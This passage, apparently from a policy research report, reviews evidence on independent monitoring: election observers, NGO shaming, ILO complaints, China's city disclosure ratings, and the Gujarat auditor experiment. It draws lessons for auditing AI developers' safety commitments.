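| Asian Network for Free Elections | Organization of American States |

Half of the strict observers, then, belonged to governments or to bodies that governments created. The National Democratic Institute and the International Republican Institute are NGOs, but they have long relied on US government grants, so they would do poorly on a test of independent funding. They were still willing to criticise. Whether a monitor depends on the government it is judging may matter more than whether it depends on any government at all.

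The quality rating counts missed violations but not false accusations, so an organisation that condemned every election it attended, clean or rigged, would score 100 per cent. Separately, Kelley found many cases of observers being too lenient and no evidence that any had invented fraud, so she usually treats the harshest verdict as the most credible. If she is right, the more aggressive observers in this period were also more accurate. But her data end in 2004, and one of her two benchmarks is the opinion of a government with its own foreign policy interests.

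A later case shows why extending the rule would be rash. The Organization of American States criticised Bolivia's 2019 election, and large protests followed. Morrison, Savun and colleagues (2023) note in *Competing Verdicts* that critics have since accused the organisation of judging hastily from faulty data analysis and of apparent bias against the president, Evo Morales. A harsh verdict can therefore be badly founded even when it comes from an intergovernmental body that had passed Kelley's test.

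NGOs also have reasons to be lenient. Kelley (2009) analysed 591 election observation missions in *D-Minus Elections* and found that observers' verdicts reflected the interests of their member states or donors, even after she accounted as far as possible for how bad the irregularities were. Fear of setting off violence also influenced whether they endorsed an election. She found differences between governmental and non-governmental observers, but concluded that neither kind could pursue its official task single-mindedly. An NGO that depends on grants from an intergovernmental body may be no more neutral than that body.

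Observers' judgments also seem to depend on where the election takes place. According to *Double standards* (Dodsworth 2018), Western observers from 1991 to 2012 were less likely to allege significant fraud in sub-Saharan Africa than at elections of the same quality elsewhere. Averaging an observer's record across continents would hide this difference.

It is harder to say whether strict observers improve elections. In Kelley's data, 61 per cent of elections with at least one high-quality observer were acceptable, compared with 49 per cent of those with only lenient observers and 48 per cent of those with none. But governments choose whom to invite, and strict observers sometimes refuse to go, as the OSCE did in 2008 when Russia put obstacles in its way. Some of the difference may therefore come from which countries strict observers visit. Experiments that send observers to randomly chosen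 polling stations avoid this problem.

### Inviting a second opinion

A government that expects criticism from some election observers can also invite friendlier ones. Azerbaijan had a small number of Western observer missions at its elections in 1998 and 2000. By 2013 it had more than 20 groups, and analysts suspected it of trying to drown out the OSCE. In a 42-page report on the 2020 parliamentary election, the OSCE said that restrictive laws had prevented genuine competition. The Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, issued a ten-page report calling the same election open, free and democratic.

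Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024), in *Zombies Ahead*, identified 141 organisations that observed elections between 2000 and 2020. They class an observer as low quality if it is neither willing nor able to report fraud. Such observers attended about 23 per cent of elections in 2000 and 39 per cent in 2020, while the number of elections with high-quality observers stayed fairly steady. Countries with close ties to Russia, or belonging to regional organisations made up mostly of authoritarian states, were more likely to host low-quality observers. Part of the problem is that some observers cannot publish their findings. The southern African regional body trains its observers and has a code of conduct, but its member states do not let it release the observers' final reports.

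The tactic appears to work. Morrison and colleagues studied 115 countries that were not liberal democracies between 1990 and 2012, using international press reports of verdicts from 26 intergovernmental bodies and 17 NGOs. They estimate that from 1990 on, when at least one mission criticised an election, another contradicted it 46 per cent of the time. Since 2000 the figure has been 55 per cent. Their model predicts about 12 protests or other contentious events after unanimous criticism, but fewer than two when the observers disagree. In a survey experiment in Turkey, people who read conflicting verdicts thought better of the election than people who read only the criticism.

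More monitors may not mean more pressure, because few voters can tell one observer group from another, and a worthless verdict can cancel out a careful one. Observers from the region may also be more popular than Western ones, whatever their methods. After the 2013 election in Zimbabwe, President Robert Mugabe dismissed Western critics and said that his country accepted "the judgment of Africa".

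Much the same could happen with companies. Nothing in the AI accord of September 2026 would stop a signatory from responding to a harsh outside report by paying for a more favorable one.

### Governments reviewing one another

In the UN's Universal Periodic Review, which began in 2008, states examine each member state's human rights record in turn. They make recommendations, each of which the government under review accepts or declines. NGOs can submit information, but only states make recommendations. The review can therefore show whether states hold back criticism, but not how NGOs would have judged the same country in the same setting.

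On average, states comment less severely on their strategic partners. North Korea is an extreme example. From 2008 to 2021, political closeness was the main influence on whether it praised or shamed another country.

But governments accept a recommendation from a friendly state more often than one with the same content from another country. A monitor that rarely criticises may therefore have more influence when it does, so the most aggressive monitor is not necessarily the most useful. An NGO that criticises everybody has no friendship to put at risk, and its targets may find it easier to ignore.

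The acceptance rates are limited evidence, because accepting a recommendation is easy and the rates don't measure whether any government treated its people better afterwards. A friendly state may also know which points its partner is ready to concede, and limit its criticism to those.

### Which countries NGOs write about

NGOs are also selective, though for different reasons. Ron, Ramos and Rodgers (2005), in *Transnational Information Politics*, studied how much Amnesty International wrote about each country from 1986 to 2000. Amnesty wrote more about countries with worse abuses. But it also wrote more about powerful states, countries that received US military aid, countries already in the news and countries it had covered before. Interviews with staff suggested that this was partly deliberate, since reports on prominent countries are more useful to campaigners.

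This doesn't make any particular report false, but it makes counting reports a poor way to find out which governments behave worst. The government of a small, obscure country can abuse people for years without much attention from the best-known monitor. But Amnesty also wrote more about recipients of American military aid, which Washington had reason not to criticize, so it may have reported some abuses that governments avoided.

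Critics have also questioned whether NGOs get their facts right, especially in wars. *NGO Fact-Finding for IHL Enforcement* examines Amnesty and Human Rights Watch publications on Yemen, Ukraine and Gaza from June 2014 to September 2016. It argues that the groups' fact-finding is weak and conflicts with their political advocacy, and it questions their military expertise, sources and choice of cases. The article appears on the website of NGO Monitor, an Israeli organisation that regularly attacks human rights groups for their treatment of Israel. NGO Monitor therefore has a stake in the dispute, and it is also selective in choosing its targets.

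One part of the criticism is strong whoever makes it. Whether an air strike was lawful often depends on what the commander knew and what the target was. An investigator can photograph a ruined house and interview the neighbours, but usually can't see the intelligence behind the strike, and being independent of the army probably makes access less likely. The army has that intelligence, but also has a strong incentive to interpret it in its own favour. The claim that NGOs must have little impact because wars and civilian deaths have continued is less convincing, because wars have too many other causes for that to be a fair test.

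### NGOs that answer to governments

All these comparisons assume that NGOs can be told apart from governments, which is not always easy at the UN. NGOs with consultative status can attend UN meetings and speak, and some of them are government-organised NGOs, which a state sets up or controls but presents as independent. In 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists examined 106 NGOs with consultative status from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan for its *China Targets* investigation. It reported that more than half had close ties to the Chinese government or the Communist Party.

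Groups like these can praise a government in a debate where genuine NGOs are criticising it, and they take up speaking time that others could have used. Morrison and colleagues mention similar groups in election observation, which hide undemocratic sponsors behind harmless names.

They also distort research. A study that sorts monitors by legal form will put such a group in the same category as the Carter Center, which makes NGOs as a class look more lenient than the independent ones are. The study could also make the opposite mistake and treat an independent body as an arm of the state. Governments created the Aarhus committee and are supposed to fund it, yet its nine members have ruled against governments at the request of ordinary citizens.

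## Statistical studies of whether private monitoring changes conduct

Harsh and accurate monitoring may not change behaviour. To test whether it does, researchers collect yearly data on many countries and check whether heavier monitoring is followed by better conduct. Most of these studies concern human rights, where monitors rely mainly on publicity.

### Shaming and government abuse

Hafner-Burton's *Sticks and Stones* (2008) was the first global analysis, and it covered 145 countries from 1975 to 2000. She measured private monitoring by the number of press releases and background reports that Amnesty International published on a country each year. She also counted human rights articles in Newsweek and The Economist, and recorded whether the UN Commission on Human Rights had condemned the country. An index from 0 to 3 shows how many of these three sources criticised the country.

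She separated two kinds of abuse. One score, from 0 to 8, covers what she calls political terror: killing, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment. The other, from 0 to 6, covers violations of political rights, such as abuse of the electoral process. She then compared each year's shaming with the next year's scores, controlling for past abuse, wealth, population, democracy, war and treaty membership.

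Countries that Amnesty criticised more had higher terror scores the following year, but their political rights were no different. The increase in terror was statistically significant but very small. Going from the lowest Amnesty coverage in the data to the highest would add about 0.1 points to the terror score after a year, and about 0.4 points if coverage stayed that high indefinitely.

The combined index shows no clear effect on terror as a whole. But when Hafner-Burton split terror into its parts, each extra source of criticism was associated with more torture (0.047 points on a scale from 0 to 2) and more disappearances (0.029 points). Chance alone would produce results that large less than 2 per cent of the time.

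She also concluded that governments often improve political rights after being shamed, but in her main model the improvement is too small to distinguish from zero. It looks stronger after three years, when violations are 0.07 points lower on the six-point scale.

Shaming may work only in certain conditions. Hafner-Burton found that it did no more good in democracies, or in countries that had ratified human rights treaties, than elsewhere. Murdie and Davis (2012), in *Shaming and Blaming*, used data on shaming by more than 400 human rights organisations. They combined this with data on whether rights groups were present inside the country and whether outsiders were also pressing the government, according to OpenGlobalRights' summary of the study, *Shaming and blaming*. They found that shaming can improve conduct "with the right combination of partners and conditions", in the words of openDemocracy's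 version of the summary, also titled *Shaming and blaming*.

This is plausible, since local groups can keep up the pressure after foreign newspapers lose interest. But rights groups can work more easily under governments that tolerate them, and those governments may be more willing to reform anyway. The combination of local groups and shaming could therefore predict improvement without causing much of it.

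### Union complaints and government self-reports

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, gives outsiders a formal role in monitoring. *International Monitoring and Labor Rights*, a working paper by Ma (2025), compares two of its committees. The Committee of Experts reviews governments' own reports on the conventions they have ratified, and gives outsiders very little say. The Committee on Freedom of Association takes complaints from unions, employers' associations and NGOs, even against governments that have ratified none of the relevant conventions. Both committees are part of the same organisation and deal with workers' rights to organise and bargain collectively, so the comparison avoids many of the differences between international organisations.

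Ma used records from 177 countries between 1985 and 2012, and measured conduct with an index of 37 kinds of violation. Of these, 21 concern the law, such as a ban on strikes, and 16 concern practice, such as sacking or murdering union members. A higher score means better protection.

Ma estimated the effect of self-reporting by comparing 23 countries that ratified both main conventions during the period, and so came under the experts' review, with similar countries that had not. Their laws improved by roughly as much as if each had stopped excluding industrial workers from unions. From the fourth year on, the estimated improvement is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Ma detected no change in actual practice.

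Each additional report by the complaints committee was associated with a rise of 0.070 points in the law score and 0.113 points in the practice score the next year. These effects are small, since both scales run to more than 27 points. The average country faced about six complaints over the whole period, each lasting two or three years. Ma estimates that together these complaints had about the same effect as ending one restriction in law and one abuse in practice, such as employers refusing to hire union members.

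| Monitoring | Conduct | Estimated change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty coverage, 2.7 times as much | Terror (0 to 8, higher is worse) | +0.015 | 0.004 to 0.026 |
| One more source of criticism | Terror (0 to 8, higher is worse) | +0.055 | −0.03 to 0.14 |
| One more source of criticism | Political rights violations (0 to 6, higher is worse) | −0.019 | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| One more ILO complaint report | Labour law (0 to 28.5, higher is better) | +0.070 | 0.01 to 0.13 |
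| One more ILO complaint report | Labour practice (0 to 27.5, higher is better) | +0.113 | 0.04 to 0.19 |

The first three rows come from Hafner-Burton and the last two from Ma. Each interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Ma's practice result is more robust than the law result, because without the control variables the law estimate falls to 0.027 and could easily be zero.

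The comparison between the committees is uneven. Only 23 countries came under the experts' review, so the analysis could miss a modest improvement in practice. Complaints might also work because they respond to a particular problem, rather than because outsiders supply the evidence. To check this, Ma examined 1,651 requests from the experts to governments for more information and found no detectable effect on law or practice. That supports Ma's explanation, though a technical query is much milder than an accusation from a union.

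The complaints procedure is also only partly private, because unions provide the evidence but an official committee questions the government and publishes the report. The result is therefore better evidence for letting private groups contribute to official monitoring than for private monitoring alone.

### Monitors choose their targets

If monitors go where abuse is worst, heavily monitored countries will look bad even if monitoring helps. Hafner-Burton controls for each country's past terror scores, but she can't control for what monitors know that isn't yet reflected in the scores. If Amnesty's researchers saw a crackdown coming, they would publish more just before it, and their reports would seem to have made things worse.

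But Amnesty also tends to target prominent countries. In 2000, only three of the eleven countries with the worst possible terror score were among its ten main targets, which also included Britain and the United States. Even the direction of the bias is therefore hard to determine.

Hafner-Burton also tried instrumental variables. This method requires a factor that affects how much criticism a country attracts but has no other connection with its abuses. Researchers then estimate the effect of criticism using only the part that this factor explains. For terror, she used the size of the armed forces and the share of UN votes a country missed. She warns that these predict criticism too weakly to be much use, and the resulting estimate of 0.166 has an interval from about −0.4 to 0.7. A government with a large army may also find it easier to terrorise people, which would violate the method's main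 assumption.

The instruments for political rights predict shaming much better, and the estimated effect is a fall of 0.123 points, which is borderline statistically significant. But these instruments include American military and development aid, and donors sometimes press governments directly to hold elections.

Hafner-Burton also compared each of 40 countries with itself over time, from 1984 to 2000, which removes lasting differences such as culture or geography. In this test, the improvements in political rights were indistinguishable from zero in every region, and the increase in terror remained clear only in the Americas. I put more weight on this test than on the instruments, though 40 countries is a small sample.

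Ma's study of complaints also compares each country with itself over time, but the timing of complaints can still bias the comparison. Unions are most likely to complain after an unusually bad year, and the following year would probably have been better even without a complaint.

### More monitoring uncovers more abuse

Researchers can count only the abuses that somebody recorded, and monitoring affects how many are recorded as well as how many occur. Suppose police torture 100 people in a year and monitors learn of 20 cases. The next year an NGO opens an office in the capital, torture falls to 80 cases, and monitors learn of 32. Recorded torture has risen by 60 per cent even though actual torture has fallen by a fifth. Conversely, when a government drives monitors out, recorded abuses can fall while actual abuses rise.

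This could explain much of Hafner-Burton's pattern even if shaming had no effect on conduct. Her terror scores come from the US State Department's annual reports, whose writers can learn from the same publicity that she counts as shaming. Extra attention would uncover more torture, which happens in secret, but would affect the political rights score less because elections happen in public. Terror would then seem to get worse after shaming while political rights did not. She acknowledges that reporting problems could account for her results, and that shamed governments might have used even more terror if nobody had criticised them.

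The same problem can make monitoring look more effective than it is in Ma's study, which measures the change in a country's score from the year of a complaint report to the year after. The index draws partly on ILO reports, so a report can lower that year's score by bringing violations to light. If there is no report the next year, the score recovers even if conduct has not improved.

Ma tested for this by removing every violation that only the ILO had recorded. The estimate for practice fell only slightly, from 0.113 to 0.107. Ma's text describes this result as only marginally significant, but in the table of results it is significant at the strictest of the usual thresholds. The check helps but doesn't settle the matter, because the index also draws on the annual survey by the international trade union confederation, which itself files complaints with the ILO. A union that has documented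 a case can easily use it for both a complaint and the survey.

### Governments can change the kind of abuse

Hafner-Burton suggests two reasons why political rights might improve while terror worsens. A government may be able to change an election law but not control its police or local militias. Or it may make an easy improvement and use terror to cancel it out. Her example of the second is Nigeria under General Sani Abacha, who seized power in 1993. Amnesty, the Western press and the UN all condemned him. He held local elections, but his forces terrorised people to keep them away from the polls.

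A study with a single score for human rights might have recorded no change in Nigeria, or even progress. Separate scores reveal this shift if someone records both abuses. They can't reveal a shift from public beatings to secret ones that nobody reports, which would look like an improvement. Ma's separation of law from practice has the same strength and limit. If a government legalises strikes while its officials quietly threaten the organisers, its score for law will rise, but its score for practice will fall only if the organisers report the threats.

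### Commitments backed only by reputation

These studies mostly concern governments with legal obligations, and shaming can do more than damage a government's reputation. Murdie and Peksen (2013), in *The impact of human rights INGO activities on economic sanctions*, found that activity by human rights organisations made other countries more likely to impose sanctions on repressive governments. The United States had offered Cambodia, one of Ma's examples of legal reform, larger export quotas for clothing if it complied with labour standards. Some of the improvement that researchers attribute to monitoring may therefore be a response to such penalties or rewards.

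The Aid Transparency Index is closer to a test of reputation alone. Publish What You Fund, an NGO, ranks aid donors by how much they disclose, which for most of them is largely a voluntary promise. The 2020 edition covered 47 donors and 35 indicators (Weaver 2020, *The promise*). *A Race to the Top?* (Honig and Weaver 2019) evaluated the index's influence using statistics and interviews with 465 people involved in aid in seven countries, and concluded that it had real power over donors' norms. Publish What You Fund's summary of the study, *Does the Aid Transparency Index work?*, credits this influence to the index's independence and its practice of checking the ratings with donors and outside reviewers.

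Donors responded very unevenly, so an average would be misleading. In a published correction, Honig and Weaver give the coefficients from one model, without standard errors. Coverage by the index has a coefficient of −9.038, and a second term, which lets the effect differ between organisations, adds 37.97, for a net effect of about 29. Honig and Weaver also note that an agency's independence made an important difference among specialised aid agencies, but not among other bodies that give aid.

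A more basic limit is that the NGO chooses which donors to rank and what to count, and a donor can raise its score by publishing whatever the index counts. A higher score is fair evidence that a donor kept a promise to publish, but it doesn't establish that the money was better spent, which Weaver treats as the real purpose of transparency.

According to Snyder (2019), the evidence on shaming is mixed, its effects depend on conditions, and causes are hard to sort out. These studies broadly fit that description. Improvements are easiest to find in things that outsiders can read and the monitored party can easily change, such as labour codes and published data. An AI developer's safety framework has both features, so public pressure may well produce better frameworks. Whether staff ran the promised tests is harder for outsiders to see, as is how employers treat union members. The more encouraging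 results on that sort of conduct, from Ma and from Murdie and Davis, involve unions or local groups close to what happened, and a ranking of AI developers based on their own documents has no equivalent source.

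## Field experiments with independent monitors and auditors

Field experiments avoid the problem of monitors choosing their own targets, because researchers choose the targets at random. The monitored and unmonitored groups should differ only by chance beforehand, so a large difference between them afterwards is probably an effect of the monitoring. Researchers have run such experiments on city governments, polling stations, village road projects and factories.

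### An NGO's ratings of Chinese cities

Since 2008 China's central government has required cities to publish information about pollution, such as which factories broke emission limits and how officials handled complaints. Many cities publish only part of it. The Institute for Public and Environmental Affairs (IPE), a Chinese NGO, scores cities' disclosure out of 100. A city that does everything the rules require gets 60 points, and the remaining 40 are for making the information timely and easy to use.

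For *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates* (2019), Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues worked with IPE to score 50 cities that nobody had rated before. They paired cities with similar scores and picked one from each pair at random. IPE published the scores of those 25 cities, and the researchers mailed reports to the cities' environmental bureaus. The other 25 cities did not know they were being scored.

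Both groups started at about 40 points. After one year, the rated cities averaged 48.8 and the unrated cities 41.5. After two years, the averages were 53.4 and 46.3. The ratings therefore added about seven points, roughly half of the rated cities' total improvement. Anderson and colleagues attribute the other half to pressure from the central government, which affected both groups. The first-year result is statistically strong. The second-year result is weaker, because a gap that large would appear about 6 per cent of the time even if ratings had no effect.

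They explain the effect with a model close to the inspection game described earlier. The central government can pay a cost c to monitor a city. A city that ignores the rules costs the central government δ in public discontent, and a central government that catches the city recovers a share e of that loss. If cities break the rules with probability p, monitoring gains the central government epδ on average. As in that game, the violation rate settles where this gain equals the cost:

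epδ = c, so p = c/(eδ).

With the invented values c = 0.2, e = 0.5 and δ = 1, cities break the rules 40 per cent of the time. If an NGO does half the monitoring work, c falls to 0.1 and the violation rate falls to 20 per cent. An NGO could also reduce violations by making the public angrier about them, which would raise δ.

Anderson and colleagues favour the explanation that the ratings saved the central government monitoring work. Scoring one city took their team about a week of one person's work, and the ratings had little effect on what citizens and news media wrote about pollution. But this evidence is indirect. In interviews, only five of ten officials in the rated cities had heard of the ratings, compared with three of ten in the unrated cities. Three officials in rated cities said they had used IPE's report to improve what they published, so some of the effect may have come from practical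 advice.

The effect in other cities could be larger or smaller than seven points. The researchers chose cities they expected to respond, which would make the effect larger there than elsewhere. But unrated cities improved almost as much as rated ones if another city in their province was rated, so comparing the two groups understates what the ratings achieved.

A city can publish more about its pollution without reducing it. *Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality* (Liu, Buntaine and colleagues, 2025) followed the same 50 cities until 2020. Fine-particle pollution fell by 9.6 per cent in the rated cities relative to the unrated ones. Satellite measurements gave similar results, so tampering with monitoring stations is unlikely to explain the fall. Large factories in the rated cities also exceeded their emission limits on 37 per cent fewer days,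 though this estimate is imprecise. The improvement came from factories with the worst records.

Liu and colleagues think local officials regulated factories more strictly once others could see what they were doing. Rated cities carried out 90 per cent more inspections than unrated cities. But the inspection records begin in 2017, after the ratings had started, so nobody can check whether the two groups inspected equally often before the ratings.

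In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2022) tested publicity more directly in another nationwide experiment in China. They assigned firms that had violated pollution standards to public or private appeals from citizens. Public appeals to the regulator on social media substantially reduced violations and emissions, while private appeals had a more modest effect. Regulators made more effort when the researchers added "likes" and "shares" to the public appeals. If this holds for auditors too, a report that the public can read will probably achieve more than one that goes only to a company's board.

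### Observers who prevent fraud or move it

In *Field experiment estimate of electoral fraud in Russian parliamentary elections*, Enikolopov, Korovkin and colleagues (2012) studied the December 2011 election, in which independent observers were randomly assigned to 156 of Moscow's 3,164 polling stations. The observers were volunteers with a civic group called Citizen Observer. By comparing stations with and without observers, the researchers estimated that the real vote share of the ruling party, United Russia, was at least 11 percentage points below the official result, according to the study's abstract as reproduced on Election Updates, a Caltech blog.

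The method detects ballot stuffing on election day, according to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow* (2013). The estimate is a minimum because some fraud may also have happened at observed stations. A separate calculation, cited in *2011 Russian legislative elections* (2012), a presentation from the Moscow university HSE, put nationwide fraud at 12 million votes, or 18 per cent of those cast.

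The Moscow result is good evidence of how much fraud happened at stations without observers, but much weaker evidence that observers reduced fraud across the city. If organisers had moved all the ballot stuffing that observers prevented at their stations to the other 3,008, and stations were of similar size, United Russia's share at each would have risen by only about 0.6 points. The gap between observed and unobserved stations would therefore look almost the same whether observers had stopped the fraud or moved it.

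A second experiment at the same election was less encouraging. Buzin, Brondum and Robertson (2016), in *Election observer effects*, report that 768 observers, randomly assigned to polling stations in 21 Russian cities, had only small effects on turnout and the ruling party's vote. There may have been less ballot stuffing in those cities than in Moscow, or officials may have used methods that an observer in a polling station can't stop, such as pressing employees to vote or changing the totals later. The average effect across cities can't distinguish between these explanations.

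In *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, Ichino and Schündeln (2012) used an experiment in Ghana to test whether observers cause irregularities to move to places without observers. They studied voter registration in 2008, when party agents could bring ineligible people to register. Some constituencies received no observers. In the others, observers went to some areas but not to neighbouring ones. This let them compare observed areas with their unobserved neighbours and with places far from any observer.

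An example shows why both comparisons matter. Suppose two neighbouring areas would each have 60 false registrations without an observer. An observer in one area cuts its number to 30, but party agents move 15 of the blocked registrations to the other area, which then has 75. A researcher who compared only these two areas would credit the observer with preventing 45 false registrations. But the total fell from 120 to 105, so the observer prevented 15.

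In Ghana, voter registration grew by about one-sixth less in observed areas than in unobserved areas of the same constituencies. Some of the missing registrations appeared to move to nearby areas. But registration also grew less in constituencies with observers than in those without, so the observers seem to have prevented some irregularities altogether.

Spillovers worked in the opposite direction in China, where unrated cities improved when a neighbour was rated. This may be because a city government can't move and may expect to be rated next, whereas a party agent can drive to another registration centre. Monitoring a few sites is therefore more likely to succeed if violators can't easily move their activities, or can't find out which sites the monitor will visit.

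### Government auditors and villagers in Indonesia

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken 2007) is the closest experiment to a direct comparison of state and grassroots monitoring. It studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. To estimate how much money had gone missing, Olken compared what village officials said they had spent with engineers' estimates of what each finished road should have cost, which were based partly on samples dug from the road.

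Some villages learned in advance that the government's audit agency would certainly audit their project. The usual chance was about 4 per cent. In others, Olken tried to involve more villagers in monitoring by having invitations sent out to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. In some of these villages, people also received forms for anonymous comments.

The certainty of an audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. Grassroots participation had little effect on average. It reduced theft of wages, which villagers had a personal reason to prevent because the money was owed to them, but not theft of building materials, which each villager could leave others to complain about. This matches Dai's point about individual victims.

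These results count against any general claim that monitors outside government do better than the state. But the villagers in Olken's study, unlike an NGO's paid investigators, were neighbours of the officials they were supposed to challenge, and most could not tell by looking whether a road contained enough gravel. The two treatments also differed in strength, since one made a professional audit certain while the other mostly got more people to attend a meeting. The audit agency belonged to the state but was independent of the village officials it audited.

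The audits also led village officials to give more of the project jobs to their own relatives, which auditors were less likely to treat as an offence. Some officials had apparently switched from one way of profiting to another because of the monitoring, much as observers in Ghana pushed some irregularities into neighbouring areas.

### Auditors whom factories choose and pay

An auditor can be outside government and still depend on the party it audits. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested how much this matters in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the scheme they studied, the plant hires and pays a private audit firm, which is supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water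 pollutants, and report to the plant and the state regulator.

The scheme already had safeguards. Audit teams needed recertification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could keep a client for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed an inaccurate report could lose its certificate. But plants could shop around for a lenient auditor, and auditors known for strictness risked losing business.

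The low prices of audits suggested that many were not genuine. Most of the plants made textiles, and taking all the required measurements at a textile plant would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees. Among plants that kept the old system, those that reported a payment had paid 24,000 rupees on average. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300.

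The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. In 2009 the researchers randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system for two years.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Researchers assign an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a negotiated price | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
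| Checks on the auditor | Little oversight | Engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranges from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees |

Auditors were randomly assigned, so a plant could not dismiss one for reporting unfavorable results. Their fee came from a central fund, financed with money the researchers had raised for the study, so it did not depend on pleasing the plant. The fee was high enough to cover the measurements with a little left over.

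College staff made unannounced visits, called back-checks, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, the researchers used the back-checks to rank auditors by accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

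### What the auditors reported

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had the colleges check plants under the old system. The auditors there had not known that this might happen. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, while the colleges found that 59 per cent did. The auditors placed 73 per cent of plants between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent in the colleges' checks.

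Some plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, which bribery would not explain. The auditors may have skipped the measurements, since writing down a plausible number just under the limit is cheaper than testing the smoke.

The new system removed most of the false reports. The table covers all the pollutants, and its figures for the new system are calculated from Duflo and colleagues' estimates.

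| | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new arrangement seems to have mattered more than whether it attracted more honest auditors. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it worked under the new system. A stricter test, which subtracts the back-check reading from the auditor's reading at each plant, gives a result in the same direction within firms but is too imprecise to be conclusive.

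Better auditing did not stop plants from avoiding audits. About three in ten plants filed no report in a given year, and the rate was similar under both systems. Duflo and colleagues found signs that the dirtiest plants were especially likely to avoid audits under the old system.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups, including plants that had never filed a report. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary from plant to plant). The margin of error is wide, from about 0.02 to 0.40. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

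The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants had cleaned up, but many remained above the limit. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It ordered or threatened closure, or had the power cut off, in fewer than 10 per cent of its actions against plants slightly over the limit, but in over 70 per cent of those against plants with readings more than ten times the limit. A very dirty plant therefore had much more to lose from an honest report than one just over the limit.

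The estimated reduction in pollution also depends partly on a few extremely high readings at plants under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues cap the highest 1 per cent of readings, the estimate falls from 0.21 to 0.11. They argue that the extreme readings are real because those plants had long records of violations. Still, the evidence that auditors became more truthful is considerably stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

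They also tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. The estimate relies on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does and omits some of what plants spent on reducing it.

### Why the effect of payment alone is unknown

In the Gujarat experiment, plants under the new system got random assignment of auditors, central payment and back-checks together, followed by the accuracy bonus. Any one of these might account for most of the increase in truthful reporting, so the experiment can't establish that auditors tell the truth once their clients stop paying them.

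To separate the effects of the four changes, researchers would ideally test all 16 combinations. With 473 plants, each group would have about 30, too few for reliable estimates. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. If a central fund paid auditors but plants still chose them, lenient auditors would still win more business. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers.

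The bonus started a year later than the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump under the old system. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but the timing was not random. The researchers had also shown auditors how their first-year readings scored, so some may have improved because they now knew how closely others could check their work.

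The back-checks may also have improved audits on their own. When colleges began checking plants under the old system, auditors who had recently had a client checked became more accurate at those plants, even though the plants still chose and paid them. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative. If the effect is real, random re-testing could improve audits even where companies insist on hiring their own auditors, as the signatories of the 2026 AI accord do.

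Randomly assigning auditors for a year would work poorly in some industries. Duflo and colleagues note that a financial auditor needs time to learn a client's books, so longer assignments may be better in complex settings. They also think auditors may protect their reputations more carefully in a market with only a few firms, but they say recent American experience shows that concern for reputation does not reliably keep auditors honest without a regulator.

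### Penalties and measurements the monitors relied on

Each of these experiments took place within a single country, usually one whose government could punish the violations the monitor found. China's central government can hold back a local official's promotion. In Gujarat, about one plant in ten had its power or water cut off in the year before the experiment. In Anderson and colleagues' model, a local government that faces no penalty always ignores the rules, however good the NGO's information is. The Moscow observers are a partial exception because they were checking an election the ruling party was trying to win, but they still needed access to the polling stations.

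No comparable authority can assign an auditor to a government that has broken a treaty and refuses inspection. None of these experiments measured the effect of an audit when the only penalties were embarrassment or lost customers, as is the case for many voluntary AI commitments.

The monitors also had something definite to measure. One technician can test the smoke from a boiler, and another can repeat the test ten days later and expect a roughly similar result. Without repeatable tests, the Gujarat researchers could not have identified false reports or rewarded accurate ones. Some promises in an AI safety framework are almost as easy to check. If a developer promises to run a particular test before releasing a model, a second reviewer with access to the records could confirm the date and repeat the test. But two careful reviewers might still disagree about whether the model's remaining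 risk is acceptable, and a back-check would not show which of them was right.

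## Case histories of private monitors with and without access

In the field experiments, researchers chose whom to monitor, and some authority could usually punish violations. Nobody can randomly assign inspectors to nuclear test sites or rebel armies, so evidence about them comes from case histories. Six of these histories range in access from scientists whom the monitored party invited in to investigators who had to work undercover.

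### Seismometers near the Soviet test site

The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in August 1985 and urged the United States to stop too. The US government refused, citing problems with verifying compliance among its reasons. The Soviet moratorium was a voluntary commitment that Moscow could end at any time.

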